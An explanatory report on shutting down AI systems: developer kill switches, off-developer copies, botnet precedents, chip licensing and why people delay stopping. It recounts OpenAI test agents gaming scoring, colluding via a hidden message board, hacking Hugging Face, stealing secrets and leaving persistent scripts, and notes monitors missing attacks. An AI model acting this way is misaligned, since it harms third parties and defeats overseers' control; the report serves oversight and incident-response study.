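A copy with a willing sponsor doesn't need to break even. People already pay to run AI agents that lose money, out of curiosity or in the hope of a profit. Someone who wanted a rogue copy to survive could keep it running on one A100 GPU for $24 to $48 a day.

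## What does switching off the servers stop when the developer runs them?

The leading commercial models run on servers that their developers own or rent, so a developer that wants to stop its model doesn't have to search for it or ask outsiders for help. The developer's options range from ending one agent's session to cutting the power to a building.

### From one session to a whole building

Suppose a company uses an agent, built on a commercial model, to pay its invoices, and the agent starts paying the wrong people. The company can end the session and keep the agent from taking further steps by shutting down the harness, the program that makes every call to the model. But this doesn't recover the money already sent. If the agent also set up a job on the company's computer that repeats a payment every midnight, the computer will keep running that job without the model.

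The company could revoke credentials instead. If its bank cancels the agent's access to the account, the payments stop, but the agent keeps running and can try something else. If the developer cancels the company's key to the model, every agent using that key stops. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

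The developer decides whether to withdraw the model from service. Withdrawing it stops every agent built on the model, including the harmless ones, but leaves the weights in storage. Customers can then switch their agents to a different model.

A cluster is a group of machines that one program manages. Switching off one machine in a cluster may achieve little, because the program treats the loss as a breakdown and restarts the work on another machine. To stop the work, someone with administrator rights has to cancel the job or shut down the whole cluster. That person may work for the developer or for the cloud company that rents out the machines.

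The power supply belongs to the data centre's owner, who may not be the developer. Data centres have batteries, and usually generators, to keep them running when the grid fails, so someone has to disconnect those as well as the grid. Everything in the building then stops, including other customers' work, until the power returns.

| Switch | Who controls it | What it stops | What it leaves behind |
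|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | The user, or whoever runs the harness | One agent | Other agents, scheduled jobs |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Access to one service, or to the model | An agent that has lost only its tools, and any other credentials it holds |
| Withdraw a model | The developer, and any cloud partner that serves it | Every agent that uses the model | Stored weights, other models, code on other machines |
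| Stop a cluster | The developer or its cloud host | Everything running on those machines | Data on disk, copies on other clusters |
| Cut power to a building | The data centre's owner | Everything in the building | Data on disk, copies in other buildings |

None of these switches undoes harm that the agent has already caused.

### Why there is no single plug

A developer might serve one model from ten buildings, using a program called a load balancer to send each request to a server with room for it. If one building loses power, the load balancer sends that building's requests to the other nine, and most users notice a slower answer at worst. Engineers design services this way to survive fires and power cuts, but the same design means that cutting power to one building does almost nothing to stop the model.

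The developer can still stop the model because it controls the software in all ten buildings. Developers regularly replace a model everywhere with a newer version, and they can use the same tools to withdraw one. A developer could set the load balancer to reject all requests for the model, cancel every customer's key, or stop the inference servers, without knowing which building any particular agent was using.

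Switching off the servers stops only the copies that the developer keeps track of. Cloud companies sell access to some developers' models from their own data centres, and the developer would have to get the model withdrawn there too. Developers have published little about how long that would take. The developer's researchers may also be running experimental versions that no customer has used. The method also depends on the developer's staff being the only people or agents who control the shutdown software.

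### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's systems throughout, so the incident is the best test so far of whether a developer can stop its own AI. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each published a report on 26 August, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes both. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

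In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it had turned off the filters that normally block such work. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet, and let them install software only through an internal store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory. About 1,200 agents joined in, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

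Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. On either account, they were trying to pass a test, so there is no need to assume they wanted to survive.

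On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. An agent first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's own machines at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Within 13 hours the agents had administrator access to several of the company's clusters. In all, they ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

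OpenAI did not deliberately end this attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 of the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July by revoking the stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines, without knowing whose agents they were. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

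The agents that lost their access kept running. One treated the service as overloaded and waited for it to recover, while another posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. Hugging Face could protect itself by revoking credentials, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

### What delayed the stop

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged strange activity in Artifactory. OpenAI's responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs that afternoon, but they still didn't know of any link to Hugging Face.

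OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned, on 20 July, that the attacker was its own system.

| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First command on Hugging Face's machines (11 July, 16:07) | OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | 7 days 20 hours |
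| OpenAI's alert | Responders begin stopping the runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Responders begin stopping the runs | OpenAI reports all work with this family of models shut down (by 23 July) | About 4 days |
| Responders begin stopping the runs | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed (29 July) | About 10 days |

Just over eight days passed between the first command on Hugging Face's machines and OpenAI stopping the first runs. About 3% of that time came after the alert. For most of the time before it, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not stop the agents, and OpenAI, which could have stopped them, didn't know. If the two companies had made the connection when they spoke on 17 July, OpenAI could have acted two days sooner.

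However, OpenAI had earlier warnings unrelated to Hugging Face. On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it crashed. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

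Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response because their remit excluded it, along with anything after 13 July.

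During the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's storage and gained administrator control of the cluster that supplied their working environments. One group also finished its assigned task three minutes before the responders started ending runs.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). Agents did hold administrator rights there, but OpenAI could still end their runs. This may be because of which machines they took over. According to OpenAI, the agents seized machines that carried out their commands. Its account describes no takeover of the inference servers and no theft of model weights. Agents that controlled the software for starting and stopping inference servers would be much harder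 to stop.

### What the agents left behind

Ending a run does not remove what an agent has put on other machines. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a secret key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to make themselves administrators again, which they could do whether or not the agents that had stolen the key were still running.

Another agent had tampered with Artifactory so that a request for a trusted piece of software would fetch the agent's own version. If OpenAI's systems had created or restarted one of the test's target machines, that version could have loaded and run automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but switching a system off and on again could start software that an agent left behind in this way.

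Agents had also installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked every five seconds for new commands. If OpenAI had shut down all its agents on 12 July, the script would have kept checking, and only Hugging Face could have removed it. It would have received no commands, though, unless another attacker found the public dataset it was reading from.

What the model had learned also remained in its weights after OpenAI cleared the messages, though it was less visible. OpenAI erased the first message board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July. Two days later, agents found another way to leave messages and started a new board. Their model had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of its training runs.

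The clean-up took far longer than the first stop. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then rebuilt the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and any models derived from it, but it missed one version until 29 July, probably because that version got little use. OpenAI says it moved the saved versions of the model into restricted storage and removed the copies it found elsewhere. The weights therefore still exist, and someone with the right access could run them again.

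### Emergency stops since July

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. AI monitors now read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

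If the second half-hour limit had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule also means that a test should now stop unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. In June the test carried on because nobody thought it had to stop.

The alert of 27 June is a harder case. The responders had worked out that agents in a hacking test were probing a network. Even under the new rule, staff who considered this normal for such a test might call the alert false and let the run continue. Whether they would depends largely on how OpenAI defines a false alarm and whether people under pressure to finish a test apply the definition strictly.

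OpenAI says that its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the claim is easy to make once the details of an incident are known, and the next incident may look different.

OpenAI is also building tools that can find and halt every test of a given type across the company, and a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. The company told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic stop doesn't depend on someone being awake, but it will sometimes stop harmless work, and staff who lose days of results to false alarms may want to make it less sensitive.

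Every such procedure starts with an alert, so a 30-minute limit doesn't help with an attack that the monitors miss. Axios reports a trial in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic designed these attacks for the trial, so the monitors might do better against ordinary misbehaviour.

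OpenAI has had at least two more incidents. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the second pause in three months. Even if the kill switch failed, the company could evidently still stop its own training by other means.

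On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as uncertain about the cause. Ending the agent's session, the smallest form of shutdown, would not stop scripts like these once the agent had scheduled them to run.

Before any of this happened, METR had assessed how well unauthorised agents could withstand a shutdown. Its researchers examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make one that would survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

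METR based this judgement on its own tests, public research and information from the companies, but it depended on the companies for access to their internal models. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that any company could have dropped out without the public knowing, and that METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant.

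The events of July fit METR's conclusion, since OpenAI shut the agents down once it made a serious effort. But they are a weak test, because those agents were trying to pass an exam and had no particular reason to prepare for a shutdown. METR also predicted in May that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to remove within months, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

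## Can copies outside the developer's control be shut down?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. It can take down the download page, but anyone who has saved the files can put them back online. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and the developer persuades 99% of them to delete it, 100 people still have copies they could share. The developer can't send out a correction either, because loading a file of weights doesn't contact the developer, whereas phones regularly check for updates from their maker.

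Most copies of open-weight models run on machines whose owners installed them on purpose and can stop them at any time. The developer's loss of control matters when an owner wants to keep a copy running. A government can ask the large hosting companies to drop a model, which would deter casual users but wouldn't stop someone who runs it on a private machine.

Senior officials faced this problem in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, written for the research organisation RAND. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for cyberattacks. At first the ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but they lost that leverage when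 a rival model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and open weights.

### Finding a hidden copy

Someone has to find an escaped copy, or one that a criminal has set up in secret, before it can be shut down. If it runs on a rented machine, the cloud company can end the rental within minutes. But cloud companies don't usually inspect what their customers compute, so the company would probably need a lead from outside, such as a fraud victim's complaint or a payment that the police have traced. If other copies are running with other companies, perhaps in other countries, investigators have to find and report each one separately.

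The owner of a hijacked machine can switch it off but may not know that an agent is running on it. Because a restart could also restart the agent's programs, the owner would have to wipe the machine, reinstall its software and change every password stored on it. If the agent has already used one of those passwords to reach a second machine, that machine needs the same treatment.

### The record of malicious software

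The closest precedent for hunting down copies of an AI system is the fight against botnets, networks of hijacked computers controlled by one person or group. Conficker, one of the largest, began in November 2008 as a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

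To receive orders, infected computers used a formula to calculate a list of 250 web addresses each day and tried them, so the worm's author had to register only one to take command. Researchers worked out the formula, and a coalition of companies, academics and volunteers called the Conficker Working Group started registering or blocking the addresses before the author could use them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and that the group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries.

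The defenders had to block every address, because the author could send an update through any one they missed. Each computer with the new version tried 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so one missed address would have reached about 1% of the computers that day, or 10,000 out of a million. The author also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, without a web address. Nearly a million computers received the new version despite the defenders' work.

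The group still kept the author from commanding most of the botnet, and the worst known use of Conficker was to sell fake antivirus software. But cleaning the infected computers went badly. Rodney Joffe, the group's chairman, said, "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*). A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million computers were still infected.

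That estimate is wide because the defenders could count internet addresses but not computers, a problem that would also affect a search for AI copies. Many internet providers give a customer a new address every day or so, and the defenders' logs for 2009 contain 223 million different addresses, many times the number of infected machines.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used those logs to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years, although its creators had long since abandoned it. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, removing nine-tenths of them takes about five years. Several countries had set up national centres to warn the owners of infected machines through their internet providers, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere.

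The infected machines contacted the defenders' servers every day, so finding them was not the main obstacle. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw little point in acting against a botnet that no longer did anything. Providers and owners would have a much stronger reason to act against an AI system that was attacking people, so that clean-up might be faster than Conficker's. But Conficker also shows how easily the work stops once the immediate danger has passed. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs, so the neglected machines were still open to attack.

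Other botnets have recovered after being shut down. In late 2008, authorities shut down the servers that controlled Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, and the security company FireEye registered the addresses its operators would need to regain control. FireEye could not afford to keep registering addresses, and after about two weeks the operators took the botnet back.

Police went further against Emotet, which criminals used to install other malicious software. The US Department of Justice counted more than 1.6 million infected computers. In January 2021, police in eight countries seized Emotet's control servers and used them to send the infected computers an update, which removed the program that April. By November, Emotet was spreading again with the help of another botnet, TrickBot. Some of the people who could rebuild the network were still free and had its code.

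### How an AI copy differs from a worm

Large models are in some ways much easier to shut down than Conficker was. Conficker was well under a megabyte and could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer. A model with 70 billion weights is more than 100,000 times as large and needs costly chips to run at a useful speed. Conficker also went unnoticed partly because it used little computing power. A large model fills most of a chip's memory whenever it runs, and companies that rent out such chips by the hour closely track how much they are used. Copies might spread to cheaper hardware, such as the television boxes in Anthropic's test, but for now they would run too slowly there to do much.

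In other respects an AI copy would be harder to deal with. Defenders made Conficker nearly harmless by blocking its author's orders, without cleaning the infected computers, because those computers did little until orders arrived. An agent with its own weights, harness and instructions doesn't need orders. Cutting off communication between copies would stop them coordinating, but each could continue its own work. Police removed Emotet through its update channel, but an escaped agent might not have one.

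Conficker's author also adapted quickly. The second version used an encryption method that researchers had published barely two months earlier, and the author wrote the third in direct response to the blocking of addresses. A capable AI agent could change its methods in the same way. Police eventually arrested several people connected with Conficker's fake antivirus business, but they would have nobody to arrest if an AI copy had no human sponsor.

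### Measures of last resort

If copies had spread around the world, a government might consider measures that don't depend on finding each one. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three such measures for RAND, chosen because they could have global reach and the United States might carry them out alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. One pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The upper atmosphere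 would also need time to recover between explosions.

Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, and many data centres are built roughly this way. The electricity grid is more exposed, so the pulse might stop the AI by cutting its power, but everyone else would lose power too. Vermeer also warns that other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back.

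The second option is to shut down the internet. Large networks constantly send one another announcements of which addresses they can reach, and if the biggest networks all withdrew theirs at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of those networks at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad.

A program can connect to other computers without the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because it can use the addresses directly. That system looks like an easier target for a shutdown, since only 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If those servers went down, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once the answers stored elsewhere had expired.

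Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough but even less practical. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, domestic lines and private cables would carry some of the rest.

None of these methods would erase a copy, and people would have to search for the copies without the internet. For this reason, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats stopping the spread and removing the threat as separate steps. Gruetzemacher argues that if the authorities restore the network before they have dealt with the copies, they will face the same threat again. He adds that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on many devices in preparation for the network's return.

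Vermeer's third option is to send specialised AI after the rogue system. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power the rogue AI could otherwise use. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. The owners of this second kind could give it whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that might have to rely on scattered machines. But it would also need to be able to break into computers and act with little supervision, which are the abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous. Vermeer thinks tools like these are more likely to work than the other two options, although they are still highly speculative.

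He concludes that existing tools probably can't reliably stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He is considering an extreme case, a system that threatens humanity and can survive without human maintainers, which is well beyond anything that exists today. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, though he says they are probably critical to any overall plan. If the authorities know which buildings hold the copies, he expects cutting the power there to be better than a nuclear explosion. His paper is therefore strong evidence against a single worldwide switch, but only weak evidence about whether governments could shut down copies one site at a time.

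### Who could order a shutdown

Local measures need someone who knows what to shut down and has the power to do it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises RAND ran in 2025 to test this. Each had 11 to 14 participants, who played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

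In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water systems and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. If China had attacked, participants wanted to prepare for a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. These responses were incompatible, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

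They also didn't know which systems were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug first, or whether a wide shutdown was possible. Without a better guide, they started from the government's standard list of critical industries. In the second half, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. That view largely followed from the scenario's assumption that the agents were already everywhere, so the confusion in the first half is a more useful finding.

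The participants could only advise the president, and a presidential order would not have been enough, because private companies make and run most of the machines. Participants rated the government's own ability to shut these systems down as poor. They wanted arrangements with the companies, including foreign ones whose robots Americans had imported, but were unsure what form. Some wanted physical switches built into the machines, in case the attacker had taken over the software that would normally turn them off.

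In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Officials also depended on the developer for information about how dangerous its model was.

Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate, and governments and developers had no shared view of the warning signs. This can delay a response, as it did when the European officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Delay matters because, as Somani and colleagues warn, containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before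 anyone detects it.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide is for companies that offer AI services, so it may not help much with a copy that no company admits to running.

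Nobody had formal authority in the Conficker case. The working group had no official sponsor, and it could block addresses because the organisations that manage internet names agreed to help. People can cooperate quickly without a legal order when nearly all of them want the same result. But the group could not make millions of computer owners act, and it would have had even less power over an owner who wanted to keep an AI copy running.

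### Chips that need a licence

In 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building controls into AI chips, including a licence that someone has to keep renewing. The authorities could then stop a machine by letting its licence lapse, without finding it or persuading its owner to turn it off.

For such a licence to work, the manufacturer could give every chip its own identity and a way to check the licensing body's digital signature. The licensing body would then sign a message allowing a particular chip to run for, say, 90 days. The chip would verify the signature, count down the time, and slow down or stop if no new licence arrived before the time ran out. The chip wouldn't need a constant internet connection, because the owner could deliver each licence as a small file.

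This would work best against an uncooperative owner. If a criminal group ran a copy on stolen chips in an unknown warehouse, the licensing body could refuse to renew those chips' licences, and the copy would stop within 90 days. It would work less well against a copy hidden on a rented or hijacked machine, because the data centre would keep renewing its licences for its ordinary customers, which would also keep the copy running. To stop it, the licensing body would have to know which chips it was using or stop renewing licences for everyone.

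The idea is still only a proposal. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to be able to verify their location, which would help to find a chip but not to stop it. That August, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued against building any kill switch into them because hackers could exploit it. The objection is serious, because anyone who stole the licensing body's signing key could license their own chips or, if they also blocked genuine renewals, shut down other people's. In 2026 Gruetzemacher was still recommending that governments invest in a related measure, hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous system can operate.

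Licences would also not cover chips sold before the scheme began. If the world's total AI computing power doubled each year and every new chip needed a licence, older chips would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. Household devices, and chips from countries that refused to join, would stay outside the scheme for as long as people made them.

### Erasing copies, limiting them or denying them hardware

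Whether copies can be shut down depends partly on what counts as success. The hardest standard is erasing every copy. Computers infected with the Conficker worm sent a signal to defenders every day for six years, and a million were still infected at the end. A file of weights on a disconnected drive sends no signal, so nobody could confirm that the last copy was gone. Erasing every copy is impossible for a model with open weights, but it may be possible for a stolen model in the first hours, while the thief has only one or two copies and the developer's records still show where the file went.

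Keeping the number of running copies small is more realistic, because defenders only have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. If there are 1,000 copies and each makes an average of half a new copy before someone removes it, about one is left after ten generations. If each makes one and a half, there are about 58,000. Defenders therefore don't have to find copies instantly, as long as they remove them before they make an average of one new copy each. METR's concern about hidden sites matters because this average can mislead. If 5% of the 1,000 copies are with hosts who never remove them, those 50 keep making more even while defenders remove the other 950.

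Keeping copies away from the most powerful hardware would be easier still. Data centres with thousands of advanced chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and have known owners, so inspectors could watch them far more easily than every small server. A copy without access to such a data centre could still commit fraud or attack computers from a few rented chips, but it could not run thousands of instances of itself at once or train a more capable successor. Licensed chips and identity checks on large customers would help most with this.

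This limit will weaken as smaller models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's experiment, needs just one data-centre chip, so inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would not notice a copy.

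## Would people switch a system off in time?

A working off switch is useful only if someone decides to use it in time. In June 2026, OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let a test continue. Two weeks later, agents in that test broke into Hugging Face.

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry asked Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, about unplugging AI. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, he describes six properties that make a system hard to stop. It may gain power too fast for anyone to react (rapidity), or nobody may notice its power or its aims (imperceptibility). It may have no single point of failure (robustness), or people may rely on it so much that removing it does serious damage (dependence). It may be able to fight back, with anything from weapons to legal protection (defence), and it may copy itself or grow (expansionism). He thinks enough of any one of these could make a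 system very hard to unplug.

Sourbut expects competition for customers to lead developers to build robustness, rapidity and dependence into their systems. He thinks the first obstacles to a shutdown would come from people. Someone who earns a living from a system, regards it as a friend or worries about its welfare has a reason to keep it on. People who say "we can unplug it" therefore need to explain who "we" are and how those people would agree to do it.

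### Why people wait

In *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, published in Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman discusses past emergencies. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans, the mayor resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived, and more than 70,000 people were unable to leave. In 2022, NASA managers left the Artemis I moon rocket on its launch pad because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. By the time they were sure a hurricane was coming, it was too late to move the rocket.

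Newman argues that stopping does immediate harm to people the decision-maker knows, such as colleagues, shareholders and customers, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. If NASA had postponed the Challenger launch, the managers would have had no explosion to prove them right. Putting off the decision a little longer also seems reasonable each time, because the next forecast or engineering report might settle the matter, and people then make the final decision in a rush.

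Newman also cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. Senior employees had been about to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that depended on Altman staying. One of Newman's readers replied that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason, and that people with a real reason to switch off an AI would succeed. That may be so, but the evidence against an AI could be technical and incomplete, making it hard to persuade employees and investors in a few days.

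Newman chose cases in which people waited, so those cases can't show how often people wait. Launch teams often postpone flights, and most of those decisions are soon forgotten. Artemis I isn't a clear failure either, because the rocket survived the storm and flew successfully the following week. In 2016, Microsoft took only 16 hours to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users got it to produce offensive messages. But a week later, the company switched it back on by accident.

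Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have less faith in AI companies. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off systems that bring in revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when tests showed models planning to steal their own weights, the developers found reasons to dismiss each case, saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

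Such explanations are sometimes right, as the criticisms of the blackmail experiment show. But a company with a product to sell has a reason to offer them whether or not they are right. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a system smarter than people to hide its plans until it has escaped, in which case the company would get no warning.

### How false alarms delay the decision

A company can wait too long even if it weighs the costs carefully. Suppose that stopping a system costs $10 million, whether or not the alarm is real, and that failing to stop one that is out of control costs $200 million. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, stopping is cheaper on average when

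p × $200 million > $10 million

so the company should stop once p is above 5%.

Suppose also that one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a daily check flags 90% of dangerous runs. The check's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The table shows how likely a run is to be dangerous after one, two or three alerts in a row, if the check's mistakes on different days are unrelated.

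| False-alarm rate | After one alert | After two | After three | When the company should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 89% | 99.9% | Day 1 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 24% | 85% | Day 2 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.4% | Day 3 |

The first alert is weak evidence of danger because dangerous runs are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first check of 100,000 runs would flag 90 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones. A company that ignored a single alert would usually be right, and its staff would get used to ignoring them. Meanwhile, a dangerous run would have an extra day or two to do damage, which this calculation leaves out.

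The wait gets longer as people come to depend on the system. If stopping costs $100 million, p has to reach 50%, and a company with a 5% false-alarm rate should wait for a third alert. If the company can pause a single test for $1 million, p has to reach only 0.5%, so it should act on the first alert. This supports OpenAI's new rule of pausing when in doubt, at least for small pauses.

A company may also ignore harm to other people. If a loss of control would do $2 billion of damage, but the company would pay for only $200 million of it, society as a whole would gain from switching the system off at any p above 0.5%, while the company would wait until p reached 5%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, society would gain from switching it off on the first day, but the company would wait until the second.

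### What an outage costs

Accidental outages give a rough idea of the harm caused by suddenly stopping a widely used service. In November 2026, a fault during a network update disrupted Microsoft's email, meetings and AI assistant, Copilot, for more than 24 hours. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار*, a court hearing in Manchester paused, British pharmacies were slow to process prescriptions, and financial companies in Taiwan confirmed some deals by fax.

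The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS put the insured losses from the Microsoft 365 outage at $300 million to $500 million. Lebanon 24's *تعطل مايكروسوفت 365 في أكثر من 70 دولة* reports estimates of less than $100 million from the risk analysts CyberCube and up to $700 million from another firm. CyberCube's estimate is low partly because companies found other ways to communicate. Al Bayan's *الخسائر المؤمن عليها جراء تعطل مايكروسوفت 365 تقل عن 100 مليون دولار* points out that insured losses leave out part of the damage, since many organisations have to bear some of the cost themselves.

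Estimates for an earlier failure vary even more. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business affected more than 1,000 companies, some for up to 15 hours. International Business Times Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* gives early estimates of direct losses from $38 million to $581 million.

Both outages disrupted many services besides AI, so they are a better guide to the cost of closing data centres than of withdrawing one model. Reports on chatbot faults seldom estimate the cost. For example, The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes errors that affected Anthropic's chat service and programming tools on 23 June, but gives no estimate.

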